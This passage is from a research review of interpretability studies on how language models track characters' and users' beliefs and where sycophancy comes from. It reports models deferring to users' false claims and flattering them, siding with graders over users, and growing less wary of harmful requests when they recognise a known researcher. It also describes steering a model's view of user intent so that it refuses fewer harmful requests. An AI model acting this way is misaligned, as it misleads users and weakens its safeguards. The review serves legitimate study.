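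The mechanism may not be specific to minds either. Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *One mechanism for many mental spaces*, found that models with about 3 billion parameters use much the same selection mechanism for what someone believes, what a painting shows, what happens in a film and what was true yesterday. They trained a part of the models' activity to control one of these contexts, and it also controlled the others, with no special role for belief.

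A general system for keeping contexts apart can still keep track of beliefs. But theory of mind also includes knowing how beliefs lead to actions, which the experiments with coloured cups don't test. The best evidence on this comes from Zhu and colleagues, who steered Mistral-7B with the combined direction from the belief questions. Its predictions of what mistaken characters would do improved from 30 to 40 percent correct, so most were still wrong.

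### What is unknown about frontier models

All these interventions require access to a network's parameters, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep private for their leading models, so outsiders can only compare those models' answers. For example, *Beyond Belief Nesting* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces questions about beliefs about beliefs in which each level depends on a different event. GPT-6 Sol, an OpenAI model, correctly answered 92 percent of the questions with one level but only 32.5 percent of those with four. People also found the questions hard, though they weren't allowed to reread the stories.

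To learn why models fail, You and colleagues had to use two open models, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3-32B. By intervening inside these models, they traced many of the errors to the use of evidence for a shorter chain of beliefs. For instance, a model asked what Amy thinks Ben thinks Carol thinks may retrieve the event that determines what Amy thinks Ben thinks. GPT-6 Sol may make the same mistake, but its answers alone can't establish that.

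Leading models could also work quite differently. The lookback experiments examined models that answered at once, but a reasoning model can write "Carla didn't see the swap" and refer back to that sentence later. Its own text would then contain part of its record of Carla's belief, and the network might need lookbacks mainly to find the right sentence. Testing this in a closed model would require the same kind of intervention, which only the developer and people it gives access to the model's internals can perform.

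## Whether models represent the beliefs of the person they are talking to

A language model that can report what Bob believes about a cup of coffee may still fail to track what its own user believes. In most of the stories researchers use, a narrator names the characters, says what really happened and makes clear who saw it. The teacher who wants to open her lesson with the Great Wall does none of this. She calls herself only "I" and mentions her belief in passing, in the clause "since astronauts can see it from space". The model has to know without being told that the clause is false. The lookback mechanism finds a belief by matching the character in a question to the same character earlier in the story. It is unclear what the mechanism would match when the question is about the user.

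Users also change their minds, sometimes between messages and without saying so. And because the model is answering the user, it should usually correct the teacher's mistake about the wall, whereas nobody expects it to tell Sally where her marble is. A model that has noticed the teacher's mistake may therefore correct it when a researcher wanted it to report what she believes.

Training may not help much either. *Mind2Dialogue* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) notes that public collections of conversations record what users wrote but not what they were thinking, so they contain few replies by someone who knew the user's unspoken beliefs. The researchers therefore simulated users, each with a changing record of beliefs, goals and moods. An assistant that could see the record wrote the replies, and the researchers then trained ordinary models on those replies without showing them the record.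 Qwen2.5-7B became much better at following users' preferences and gained 13 percentage points on a test of story characters' beliefs. OLMo-3-7B also got better at following preferences but did worse on that test. Training a model to serve users can evidently also help it follow characters' beliefs, but it doesn't always.

### Asking a model what the user believes

The best-known test of whether models acknowledge users' beliefs is KaBLE, by Mirac Suzgun and colleagues. In one task, the user writes "I believe that", followed by a claim, and then asks "Do I believe that" with the same claim. The options are yes, no and undeterminable. The right answer is always yes, because the question is about the user, not the claim. Other tasks attribute the belief to someone called James or Mary. *Belief in the Machine* (2024), an early version of the work, also includes these tasks.

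Suzgun and colleagues reported in the published version of *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025) that GPT-4o was right 98.2 percent of the time when the user's claim was true, but only 64.4 percent when it was false. Among the newer models they tested, accuracy on false beliefs averaged 95 percent when a third party held the belief and 62.6 percent when the user did. A third party's false belief is no easier to understand than the user's, so the difficulty seems to depend on who holds the belief.

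One objection is that the models understood the user and were correcting the claim. Nguyen and Salim (2026), in *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It*, tested this on ten open-weight models, including four Qwen 3.5 models from 2026. In one case, the user supposes that Pope Urban III called the First Crusade to recover the Holy Land from Buddhist rule. Gemma 3 12B pointed out that it was Urban II and that the rulers were Muslim, then answered no, which was the answer to a question about history that the user hadn't asked.

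In a sample of 9,000 responses, about 43 percent checked the claim against the facts. When the claim was false, the responses that checked it were right 25 percent of the time, compared with 76 percent for the rest. To test whether the checking caused the errors, Nguyen and Salim added an instruction about it to the prompt. The figures below are averages over the ten models and four wordings ("believe", "think", "suppose" and "am certain").

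| Instruction about fact-checking | Right when the claim is true | Right when the claim is false |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 86.2% | 48.3% |
| The model must do it | 84.4% | 37.2% |
| The model may or may not do it | 87.1% | 56.8% |
| It is not the model's job | 94.5% | 80.7% |

All three instructions mention "the user's stated belief", so that reminder could account for part of the improvement. But accuracy on false claims rose by less than nine points with the instruction that left fact-checking optional, and by 32 points with the one that ruled it out. Most of the failures on this task therefore look like cases where models fact-checked the claim when the task didn't call for it.

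The models also differed a great deal. With the verb "believe" and no added instruction, Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B acknowledged more than 90 percent of false beliefs. The newer Qwen 3.5 35B-A3B acknowledged 33 percent, but this rose to 96 percent when it was told not to check facts. Nguyen and Salim didn't test closed models, so the leading systems of late 2026 may behave differently.

Accuracy also depended on how confident users said they were. The five largest models were right at least 73 percent of the time when users said they were 0 to 80 percent confident. When users were "100% confident" of something false, accuracy fell by 18 to 48 points, probably because a flat assertion of a falsehood invites correction more than a tentative one. The largest gap in accuracy between true and false claims, 50 points, was for "I vaguely remember", but answering "no" is easier to defend there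 because, in ordinary English, people can only remember that something happened if it did happen.

If models are correcting the user, that would also explain why they do better with Mary, who isn't there to be corrected. But Nguyen and Salim didn't test that comparison, because they used only first-person statements.

Even if the models aren't misreading their users, KaBLE can't show that they represent users' beliefs. Its question repeats the user's statement almost word for word, so a program that answered yes whenever the two matched would score 100 percent. The test can still show that fact-checking interferes with acknowledging a belief.

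A user's beliefs are usually harder to infer in conversations outside the laboratory. *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (2026), a review of chatbots used for tutoring, notes that evidence of what a student knows is scattered through free-form conversation. A tutor that infers a student's misconceptions, goals and confusion may adapt its teaching better than one that only tracks which topics the student has mastered. But these states are harder to infer than mastery, and it is harder to keep the estimates stable over a conversation. For the review, the real test of any such inference is whether it changes what the tutor does next.

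### Beliefs that change during a conversation

A chatbot that corrects the teacher needs to detect whether she accepts the correction. If she does, it should stop treating her as mistaken, but it may still need to remember her earlier mistake, for instance if she asks which of her old worksheets to revise.

Nguyen, Phan and Gonzalez tested both abilities in *Dynamic Theory of Mind as a Temporal Memory Problem* (2026). They had Llama-3-70B play both sides of conversations in which someone changes their mind at a planned point. In their example, Alex assumes that a restaurant takes same-day bookings until the manager explains that it needs 24 hours' notice. Six models then answered multiple-choice questions with four options, so guessing would score 25 percent.

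| Question | Average accuracy | Llama 3.3 70B | Llama 3.1 8B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What does Alex believe now? | 63.9% | 71.3% | 57.9% |
| What did Alex believe before? | 27.7% | 40.9% | 12.1% |
| When did Alex's belief change? | 67.5% | 76.1% | 47.2% |

The smaller Llama model did much worse than chance on questions about earlier beliefs, which suggests that it was choosing a particular wrong answer. Most likely it chose the current belief, much as three-year-olds in false-belief tests point to where the marble really is. This is odd because, unlike a person who has forgotten what someone used to think, the model still had access to the earlier turns of the conversation.

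Some of the errors may come from flawed questions, since language models wrote and checked the questions and Nguyen and colleagues report no human scores. The models tested are also fairly old and small, and Alex is a character in a transcript, not the user. Still, the test shows that getting someone's current belief right is poor evidence that a model has followed how they arrived at it.

In *Lost with a Map*, Dokme and Heck (2026) studied the internal activity of eight open models when a customer changes a request, such as the day of a booking. Like beliefs, requests are things a user states and revises, so the model faces a similar problem in keeping track of them. Just before a model acted, probes of its internal activity identified fairly well which kinds of detail the customer had specified, but they identified the specific day or place with only 18 to 31 percent accuracy. At the words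 where the customer had mentioned it, their accuracy was 96 to 99 percent. When the researchers stopped later parts of the network's activity from attending to those words, the models' own accuracy fell from 47–61 percent to 20–24 percent. Blocking other stretches of text of the same length made almost no difference. The models seem to leave the details where the customer wrote them and look them up when needed.

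A revised request doesn't overwrite the old one. Probes could still read the old value at its original place nearly as well as the new value at its own. The old value also kept influencing the models' choices, though less than before the change. Four turns later, half the models didn't clearly rely more on the customer's new words than on the old ones, and the other half relied more on the old ones. A chatbot built this way could acknowledge that the teacher no longer believes the myth and later treat her as if she still did.

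A model's internal estimate of the user can also change without any sign in its reply. In *Do LLMs Change Their Minds About Their Users… and Know It?*, a small study of Llama 3.2 3B, the model's estimate of the user's age shifted immediately when the user announced that someone else had taken over. When the change was abrupt and unannounced, the shift took one or two turns. The model rarely acknowledged the new user or acted on the difference.

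### Reading what a model assumes about its user

*Designing a dashboard for transparency and control of conversational AI* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes the forerunner of this work, a prototype dashboard that shows people what a chatbot assumes about them. The researchers could read a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from the internal activity of an open model, using probes trained on artificial conversations based on stereotypes of each group. They also steered the model to change how it responded.

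Probes trained in this way learn to predict who the user is, or is supposed to be. But a model can be wrong about the user, and its reply depends on what it assumes. In *Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025) at Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, therefore tried to read the model's assumptions directly. They built their method around three definitions.

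- **Revealed belief** is what the model's replies show it to assume about the user. To find it, researchers add a question to the conversation that the model can't answer well without assuming something. If it says to renew a driving licence at a centre in Tokyo, it has taken the user to live in Japan.
- **Consistency** means that what researchers read from the network matches the revealed belief.
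- **Control** means that changing the network's activity, so that they read a different attribute, changes the revealed belief to match.

To put a number on a revealed belief, they collect *N* replies and give each to another language model, which judges what the reply assumes. The judge answers a multiple-choice question *m* times with the options in a different order, because order can affect its choice. If *pᵢⱼ*(*a*) is the probability that the judge gives to attribute *a* for reply *i* and ordering *j*, the revealed belief in *a* is the average

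*p*(*a*) = (1/*Nm*) Σᵢ Σⱼ *pᵢⱼ*(*a*).

Suppose a model twice advises a user on what to wear to a wedding. The first reply recommends a dress, and the judge's average probability for "female" is 0.9. The second mentions dresses and suits, and the average is 0.5. The revealed belief in "female" is the mean of the two, 0.7. Choi and colleagues kept an example in their training data only if the most probable attribute was the one they had described to the model and its probability was more than 0.01 higher than without any description. This excludes cases in which the model only used a default, such as assuming that everyone lives in the United States.

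They then fine-tuned a copy of the model to act as a decoder. It receives the original model's internal activity and answers questions about it in plain language, such as "What does the model think the user's nationality is?"

On real conversations, the decoder for Llama-3.1-8B correctly identified the user's gender 61 percent of the time, while asking the model gave the correct answer 56 percent of the time. The decoder matched the model's revealed belief 73 percent of the time, more often than a probe trained on users' actual gender did. These results would be expected if the decoder detects the model's assumptions, including the wrong ones.

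For Llama-3.1-70B, the decoder identified the user's gender correctly 47 percent of the time, compared with 26 percent for asking the model an open question and 6 percent for asking it a multiple-choice question. Choi and colleagues suggest that asking may become less reliable as models become more capable. But if the users were evenly split, guessing male or female at random would be right about half the time, so the comparison is better evidence that direct questions worked badly than that the decoder worked well.

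As with story characters, a decoder that could read attributes was not always useful for steering. One that received activity from a single middle layer read attributes about as well as one that received activity from every layer, but only the second was much use for steering. More encouragingly, the researchers found 14 neurons that made the model treat a user as French. When they turned these up, the model became more likely to name France as the user's country, and the decoder's answers changed with it, though they hadn't trained it on such interventions. In a follow-up, *Predictive Concept Decoders*, Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025) made a decoder work from a short list of concepts that people can inspect. For one user whom the prompt described as having male-pattern genetics, the relevant concepts included the names Jeff and Luis. Such decoders are evidently reading at least some associations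 with a type of person.

The method's weak point is that the added question can create the assumption it is supposed to reveal. When the researchers asked Llama to write a story about the user, the main character was almost always female. For real conversations with the smaller model, they found only two requests that worked, a Wikipedia information box and an obituary, and these worked only for gender. *Beyond the Assistant Turn* (Shekkizhar, Cosentino and Earle, 2026) proposes having the model write the user's next message instead. A model that had registered the teacher's belief might write a message in which she still thinks the wall is visible, without a researcher having to mention her belief.

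### A larger study of user traits

*User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation* covers more traits and uses many more real conversations. The researchers studied three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. After each of about 58,000 conversations and prompts, the model answered multiple-choice questions about 13 traits of the user, including income, mood, trust in AI, and whether the user wanted the truth or confirmation. The researchers then compressed the model's internal activity into 128 numbers. Using these numbers, a second copy of the model could give the same answers without having seen the conversation.

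Changing those numbers changed the model's estimate of the user. In Llama-3.1-8B, it switched the answer about the chosen trait in 78 percent of cases, compared with 21 percent for ordinary steering and 13 percent for a random change. It also switched answers about other traits in 37 percent of cases, so the model doesn't store the traits fully separately. Shifting the estimate of the user's intent from adversarial towards benign reduced refusals of harmful requests from 98 to 62 percent.

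Four of the traits shared nearly the same direction in the network: adversarial to benign, sceptical to trusting, intolerant of errors to tolerant, and hostile to conversational. This looks more like a general impression of how friendly the user is than a detailed record of each trait. A model relying on it alone would have trouble distinguishing a user who doubts its facts from one who means harm.

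The study also casts doubt on some earlier probes. The researchers trained probes on messages that began with an explicit cue about the user, as much previous work had done. On a scale where 1 is perfect, these probes scored 0.98 or 0.99 on similar messages but around 0.4 on natural conversations. Probes trained on natural conversations scored about 0.7 on such conversations. A model that has been told it is talking to a woman apparently doesn't represent this in quite the same way as one that has inferred it.

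However, the labels in this study came from asking the models, a method Choi and colleagues found unreliable for gender in a larger Llama model. The refusal experiment partly addresses this concern, since it shows that the recorded traits affect what the model does as well as what it says about the user.

Some evidence also comes from closed models. In Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic describes training one copy of a Claude model to put internal activity into words and another to reconstruct the activity from those words. The descriptions, which cover models up to Claude Opus 4.6, mention traits of the user such as gender and occupation. Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues (2026) found in *User awareness in frontier models* that when models including Claude Sonnet 5 recognise the user as a particular AI researcher, they can become less suspicious of potentially harmful requests and report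 less confidence about their own behaviour. These effects vary by model and researcher.

### Probing for a user's false belief

These methods almost always detect what category of person the user belongs to. Choi and colleagues define attributes broadly enough to include knowledge of a particular fact, but they report results for attributes such as gender, age, country, occupation and religion. Religion is the closest of these to a belief, but the decoder only picks a religious label and doesn't identify any claim the person thinks is true. *Mind Modeling* (2026) also distinguishes a user's beliefs from their other characteristics. It proposes systems that keep explicit, revisable hypotheses about a user's beliefs and goals, and that treat preferences and habits as evidence for those hypotheses.

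Knowing what category a person belongs to can still help a model guess their beliefs. In *What Helps Language Models Predict Human Beliefs* (2025), models predicted people's beliefs better when given either their demographics or positions they had already taken. Having both worked best in most cases, and which one helped more depended on the topic. The work on inferring traits from dating profiles shows how much demographic information a model can get from prose alone. But these guesses still rely on association, so they miss beliefs that are unusual for that type of person.

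*(How) do LLMs track user beliefs?* (Kamdar, 2025), a small study, tests directly whether a model represents users' beliefs. Kamdar used 121 claims that people often get wrong, such as that the Great Wall is visible from space and that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis. GPT-5-mini played users who believed the claim, disbelieved it or were unsure, without saying so outright. After an opening message, the conversation turned to something unrelated for three to six turns, then returned to the claim with a neutral question. Kamdar trained probes on the internal activity of Qwen3-8B to tell the three kinds of user apart, and tested them on claims not used in training. Guessing would be right a third of the time.

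| Where the probe read the activity | Probe | Word counts alone |
| --- | --- | --- |
| End of the opening message | 93.1% | 86.4% |
| End of the last message, after the detour | 81.7% | 57.9% |

The second row matters most because it shows that probes could still read the user's attitude after the detour, when the latest message gave little sign of it. Separate probes read whether the claim was true with 78 to 80 percent accuracy, so the network held some information about the facts as well as about the user.

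Kamdar takes the gap between 81.7 and 57.9 percent as evidence of a signal that goes beyond wording, but the probe could be picking up a confident or doubtful tone that the network retrieved from the opening message. Word counts scored 86.4 percent on that message, more than the probe scored after the detour. The result shows that information about the user's attitude is still present at the end of the conversation, but not that the network represents what the user believes as opposed to how the user sounded.

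Kamdar then blocked attention from the end of the last message to the opening one and retrained the probes. Their accuracy on the user's belief fell to between 38 and 40 percent, close to guessing, while their accuracy on the facts stayed above 80 percent. This suggests that the model goes back to the opening message for the user's belief, as Dokme and Heck's models went back to the customer's words. It doesn't seem to carry the belief through the conversation, at least not in a form that a simple probe can find. If an app dropped the teacher's first message to save space, a model like this would probably no longer represent her belief, unless a later message had repeated it.

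Late retrieval isn't necessarily mere echoing, since the lookback experiments found structured belief tracking that also works by retrieval. Steering would help distinguish belief tracking from echoing, but Kamdar's attempts at it failed. Adding the average difference in the model's activity between users who believed a claim and users who disbelieved it had no reliable effect on the replies. A second method, which copies activity from one conversation into another, also gave no consistent result and sometimes produced nonsense, perhaps because of a bug.

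Kamdar attributes the failed steering to the network having no common direction for "the user believes this". The directions for different claims had an average similarity of only about 0.15, where 1 means identical. But the probes worked on claims they weren't trained on, so the directions must share something. With only four conversations for each claim and attitude, random variation would also make the directions look less alike than they are.

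Kamdar's steering failed, but it used only the direction for the user's belief, in a single layer of a small, compressed model. In Mistral-7B, steering along the direction for a story character's belief also did almost nothing until researchers combined it with the direction for whether the statement was true. A combined direction might therefore still change what a model like Kamdar's says to a mistaken user.

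## Whether sycophancy comes from modelling the user

Suppose the chatbot assures the teacher that astronauts can see the Great Wall, although it would tell anyone who asked neutrally that they can't. It may have inferred that she wants reassurance about her lesson plan and given it to her. Or it may have treated her remark as evidence and given it too much weight, as it might if the remark came from a guidebook. Only the first explanation requires the chatbot to represent anything about the teacher, and a rough model of her would be enough.

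The two explanations for sycophancy predict different things. If the chatbot is giving the user what it thinks they want, changing its estimate of what they want should change the reply. If it is giving the user's claim too much weight, the same claim from someone else should also sway it, and a more reliable source should sway it more.

### Inferring what the user wants

Cheng and colleagues tested the first explanation by giving models messages from six collections and asking each model for its three most likely descriptions of the writer. The messages included requests for personal advice and Reddit posts whose writers other users had judged to be in the wrong. One post asked whether it was wrong to ignore reserved parking signs at supermarkets. GPT-4o gave a probability of 0.5 to the writer being annoyed by the restrictions and 0.3 to the writer suspecting they had done wrong and wanting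 reassurance.

In the collections about personal matters, "seeking validation" was the most common two-word phrase and appeared in 12 to 16 percent of the models' responses. For the Reddit posts, it appeared in 28 percent of GPT-4o's responses and 27 percent of Gemini 2.5 Pro's. In a collection of ordinary chatbot conversations, the most common phrases were mostly about creative writing.

A model's answer when asked about a user may have no influence on its normal replies, so Cheng and colleagues trained probes on the internal activity of two Llama models as they processed each message. The probes learned to predict scores from 0 to 1 that models had given the message on nine assumptions, for example that the user wants validation, wants information, or is right. Each probe computes **v**·**h** + *b*, where **h** is the average activity in one layer, **v** is the direction the probe has learned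 and *b* is a constant.

Accuracy here is the chance that a probe ranks a high-scoring message above a low-scoring one, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect probe. It averaged 0.81 to 0.85 for the 70-billion-parameter Llama and 0.72 to 0.81 for the 8-billion-parameter one, depending on which model supplied the scores.

They then steered each model by adding a multiple of **v** to its activity while it wrote. Strengthening assumptions such as "the user wants emotional support" made replies more validating and more indirect. Strengthening the assumption that the user wanted information or practical help made replies less validating and slightly less accepting of the user's framing.

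Steering a model to assume that the user wanted objectivity was expected to make it less sycophantic, but it made the replies more indirect. Cheng and colleagues suggest that a model steered away from objectivity becomes more opinionated and so more direct. If so, this direction controls writing style at least as much as an estimate of the user, and the same could be true of the other directions. People who want comfort write differently from people who want facts, so a probe that separates their messages may be detecting little more than warm language. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that the directions may capture correlated features of language, or that an unidentified factor may be the real cause.

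A comparison with more direct steering supports their explanation. They also trained probes on sycophancy itself, and steering along those directions reduced it by a similar amount. But a standard measure of reply quality fell by more than half in the worst case, compared with about 10 percent at most when they steered the model's assumptions. Steering the assumptions therefore seems to disturb less of the model's other behaviour.

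Cheng and colleagues blame sycophancy on models' wrong assumptions about users, although people who read a sample of the messages generally found the models' guesses about the writers plausible. They argue that people want different things from a chatbot than from a friend, and that models trained on conversations between humans don't adjust for this. They showed people 48 statements worded to invite reassurance. When asked what the writer was seeking from another person, people chose reassurance or comfort 94 percent of the time. When they imagined putting the same statements to an AI system, they expected reassurance or comfort 58 percent of the time. The first question was about what the writer wanted and the second about what people expected, and people might want comfort from a chatbot without expecting any. But in a second task, where people judged what the writer wanted in both cases,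 they again thought someone writing to an AI was more interested in information and practical help.

Even if the steering works through an estimate of the user, that estimate is about what kind of help she wants. A chatbot could assume that the teacher wants encouragement without representing what she believes about the wall.

### Giving too much weight to any claim

Steering these assumptions had only weak and inconsistent effects on factual sycophancy, which Shapira and colleagues think has a different cause. They took hard multiple-choice questions that four frontier models (two versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and Sonnet 5) had answered correctly, and added a sentence endorsing a wrong option. They attributed the same claim to either the user ("I believe the answer is"), a friend of the user, a professor, a textbook, several independent sources, or a lookup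 tool.

Models adopted the wrong answer far more often when a credible source endorsed it than when the user did. They also followed an unnamed source more often when the prompt gave that source a better record of accuracy. When the user and a more trustworthy source backed different wrong answers, models that changed their answer usually sided with the source. If they had changed their answers to please the user, they should have sided with the user instead. But the user had more influence than a friend with no credentials, so something about the user may still matter.

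Claude Opus 5 adopted suggested answers less often than Sonnet 5, both when they came from the user (21 percent of the time, compared with 78 percent) and when they came from a credible source (27 percent, compared with 98 percent). Opus 5 therefore looks much less sycophantic, but it also rejected many good corrections, because in half of these questions the model had started with a wrong answer and the suggestion was right. Instructions not to defer to the user also made models less responsive to reliable sources.

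To test whether the two behaviours rely on the same parts of a model, Shapira and colleagues set some of the weights (learned parameters) in two small open models to zero. For each weight *w*, they first estimated how much less likely a sycophantic answer would become without it. The estimate is −*w* × ∂ℓ/∂*w*, where ℓ is higher the less probable the model finds that answer. They protected the weights that mattered most for ordinary answers, then removed the 1,000 highest-scoring of the rest, out of billions in total. They chose these 1,000 using only examples in which a user had swayed the model.

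Some of the results below are shifts in log-odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the probability the model gives to an answer. A probability of 50 percent corresponds to log-odds of 0, and 90 percent to about 2.2.

| Measure | Llama-3.1-8B, before and after | Qwen2.5-7B, before and after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Yields to the user's opinion or doubt | 57% → 38% | 51% → 29% |
| Yields when the user disputes its answer | 85% → 49% | 38% → 15% |
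| Shift towards a reliable source's correct answer | 6.1 → 2.9 | 24.9 → 18.7 |
| Shift towards a reliable source's wrong answer | 6.5 → 3.9 | 25.0 → 15.9 |
| Social sycophancy in replies to open-ended questions | 94% → 93% | 96% → 95% |

Removing weights that supported deference to users also made the models less responsive to reliable sources, whether those sources were right or wrong. General abilities changed little, and removing random weights of similar size had almost no effect on sycophancy. When the researchers repeated the selection using only examples with reliable sources, about a third of the 1,000 weights were the same, compared with 70 to 85 percent when they repeated the original selection with new examples of sycophancy. The two behaviours evidently rely on some of the same weights, but a sizeable part of sycophancy could still be specific to users.

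One of their other tests better fits the idea that the models are pleasing the user. They added sentences such as "I'd be pleased if you said" followed by an option. A user's wish isn't evidence that an answer is correct, but on held-out questions Llama gave in 58 percent of the time and Qwen 74 percent. Updating on information can explain this only if merely naming an option counts as information. The test covered only the two small models, and the frontier models may be better at ignoring a user's wishes.

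### Whose approval is at stake

If a model agrees with users to win their approval, it has less reason to agree when they can't see the answer. Shapira and colleagues told the four frontier models either that the user would see the answer and could respond, or that only a private grader would see it. The user's false claim shifted answers by about the same amount in both cases. This wasn't because the models ignored the instruction, since they could answer questions about who would see the reply and used that information in a side task where the best choice depended on it.

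This is good evidence that the models weren't predicting the user's reaction to each question, but weaker evidence about where the behaviour came from. In both conditions the prompt said that only correctness would affect the score, so the user's approval didn't count even when the user was watching. A model that had learned to agree because raters rewarded it might keep agreeing out of habit, without predicting how the user would react.

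Training also rewards a model for satisfying the person or system that grades its answers, which may favour something different from what the user wants. Højmark and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run without safety training. They taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers another. Later versions sided more with the grader. So a model can learn to act on the wishes of someone other than the user, and it may agree with users mainly where graders have tended to favour agreement. That doesn't readily explain Shapira and colleagues' result, though, because their private grader rewarded only correct answers and the models still deferred to the user.

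### Different explanations for social and factual sycophancy

The two explanations may each be right about a different behaviour. Steering a model's assumptions about the user changed social sycophancy but had little effect on factual sycophancy. Removing weights did the reverse. The finding that removing weights had little effect on social sycophancy is less certain, because the benchmark counted more than 90 percent of the original replies as socially sycophantic, and a reply could have become somewhat less flattering and still counted.

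In *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*, Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn (2026) looked for a similar division inside two open models. They compared factual sycophancy with opinion sycophancy, in which a model gives up a neutral position and adopts the user's opinion. In each conversation, the model first corrected a false claim or declined to take sides, and the user then pushed back. The researchers trained probes to distinguish sycophantic replies from other replies in one kind of conversation, then tested the probes on both kinds.

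| | Gemma-3-12B | Llama-3.1-8B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Factual probe on factual conversations | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| Factual probe on opinion conversations | 0.91 | 0.61 |
| Opinion probe on opinion conversations | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| Opinion probe on factual conversations | 0.87 | 0.70 |
| Similarity of the two steering directions | 0.84 | −0.11 |

(A probe score of 0.5 is guessing, and a similarity of 0 means that the directions are unrelated.)

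Gemma seems to represent opinion sycophancy and factual sycophancy in much the same way, while Llama represents them largely separately. The steering results were consistent with the probe results. In Llama, steering with the direction for opinion sycophancy changed how often the model endorsed users' opinions by 59 percentage points, while steering with the direction for factual sycophancy changed it by only 19.

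Llama-3.1-8B is also one of the models Shapira and colleagues removed weights from, so their finding that social sycophancy barely changed may not hold for a model like Gemma. Opinion sycophancy also differs from social sycophancy, since a chatbot can comfort someone after a quarrel without endorsing any opinion. Nobody has yet made the same comparison for comfort and factual agreement. Baez and colleagues warn that remaining differences between their sets of conversations could account for some of the separation.

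On current evidence, a model's estimate of what the user wants probably contributes to social sycophancy, while factual sycophancy probably comes largely from a general readiness to accept claims. The two kinds of sycophancy seem to be more distinct in some models than in others.

### Telling deference from reasonable updating

If a doctor tells a chatbot what a scan showed, the chatbot should change its view. An ordinary user's opinion is also some evidence, since people are right about many things. A test that only compares answers before and after the user speaks will count some sensible updating as sycophancy.

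Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025), in *BASIL*, deal with this by adding a third party. A model first estimates how likely an outcome is, such as a negotiation ending in agreement. It estimates this again after reading that some named person expects the outcome, and again with the user in that person's place. The part of the shift that is specific to the user is

ln(*p*ᵤ/(1 − *p*ᵤ)) − ln(*p*ₜ/(1 − *p*ₜ)),

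where *p*ᵤ is the model's estimate when the user holds the opinion and *p*ₜ its estimate when the third party does.

For GPT-4o-mini, a third party's opinion raised the log-odds of agreement by 0.323 on average, and attributing the opinion to the user added 0.075. Starting from 50 percent, the probability of agreement would rise to 58 percent for a third party's opinion and to just under 60 percent for the user's. A test that only compared answers before and after the user gave an opinion would have attributed the whole ten-point rise to the user. Llama-3.2-3B moved slightly away from the third party's opinion, but attributing the opinion to the user added 0.624, so the user's identity can matter a great deal in some models.

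The third party is an imperfect control. A user who mentions only one person's opinion may seem to share it, in which case the test understates deference to the user. But the test overstates deference if the user is better placed to know than the third party.

Atwell and colleagues also compare the model's estimate with what its own other estimates imply. By Bayes' rule, the probability of outcome *X* given evidence *E* should be

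*P*\*(*X*|*E*) = *P*(*E*|*X*)*P*(*X*) / [*P*(*E*|*X*)*P*(*X*) + *P*(*E*|not *X*)(1 − *P*(*X*))].

Suppose a model estimates that a negotiation has a 40 percent chance of success, and that a concession is 60 percent likely if the talks will succeed and 30 percent likely if they won't. After a concession, its estimate of success should rise to 0.24/(0.24 + 0.18), or 57 percent. If the estimate rises only to 50 percent, and the user's optimism then pushes it to 55, the error shrinks even though the user has offered no reason. This happened regularly in the experiments. Deference tended to reduce errors when a model had changed its estimate too little, and to increase them when it had changed it too much. A smaller error therefore doesn't show that a model had a good reason to change its estimate.

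Botas, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt (2026), in *Pander Score*, measure deference in ordinary prose, where a model may soften its answer without reversing it. They wrote 32 messages about each of 349 claims, varying how strongly the user seemed to believe the claim, and removed messages that offered new evidence. Other language models then judged how much confidence each message and each reply expressed. For each claim, the researchers fitted the line

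ln(*c*/(1 − *c*)) = α + β ln(*v*/(1 − *v*)),

where *v* is the user's apparent confidence and *c* is the confidence expressed in the reply. The score is the average slope β, multiplied by 100. On a claim about social media and adolescent anxiety, Gemini 3.7 Flash had a slope of 0.38. If it would sound 50 percent confident to a user who seemed undecided, it would sound about 70 percent confident to one who seemed 90 percent sure.

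The researchers scored models separately on messages that discussed a claim and on messages that took it for granted while assigning a task. These are some of the scores from August 2026.

| Model | Conversation | Instructions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GLM-5.2 | 28 | 70 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 16 | 65 |
| Grok 4.6 | 14 | 34 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7 | 18 |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 5 | 17 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1 | 19 |

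All 18 models tested deferred more to a user's false belief when told to do a task based on it than when asked about it. If a teacher asked whether astronauts can see the Great Wall of China, a model might correct her, but if she asked for a worksheet, the same model might write one saying that they can. The researchers kept only tasks in which accuracy clearly mattered, which excluded those like arguing an assigned side in a debate. Models could also complete the tasks without repeating the false claim. For example, when asked for a sign containing an exaggerated health claim, Grok 4.6 repeated the figure, while Claude Fable 5 wrote the sign with a corrected one.

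An instruction is no better evidence for the claim than a remark in conversation, so the increase is hard to explain by the model giving claims too much weight. The model could instead be assuming that the user wants a finished worksheet and not a discussion. A simpler explanation is that it has a habit of completing tasks as worded, which doesn't require estimating what the user believes or wants.

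The score has no third-party condition, so it also includes any weight a model reasonably gives to the user's opinion. Botas and colleagues also point out that a model too rigid to accept new evidence could score well. This is a practical concern, because Opus 5 is reluctant to take corrections. The ranking of models is fairly stable across judges, but using one of the two main judges instead of the other raised the instruction scores by 6 to 34 points.

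### What memory and personal details add

If sycophancy depends on modelling the user, a model that knows more about someone should be more sycophantic towards them. Jain, Park and colleagues tested this with real conversations in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026). For two weeks, 38 American college students used a chatbot as they normally would, averaging 90 messages each. The researchers then gave five models ten personal dilemmas adapted from Reddit posts in which the community had judged the poster to be in the wrong. They counted a reply as sycophantic if it didn't suggest that the user had done something wrong.

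The model answered each dilemma either with no context or after being given unrelated synthetic conversations, a student's real conversations, or a short memory profile based on those real conversations. The last three columns show the estimated change in percentage points.

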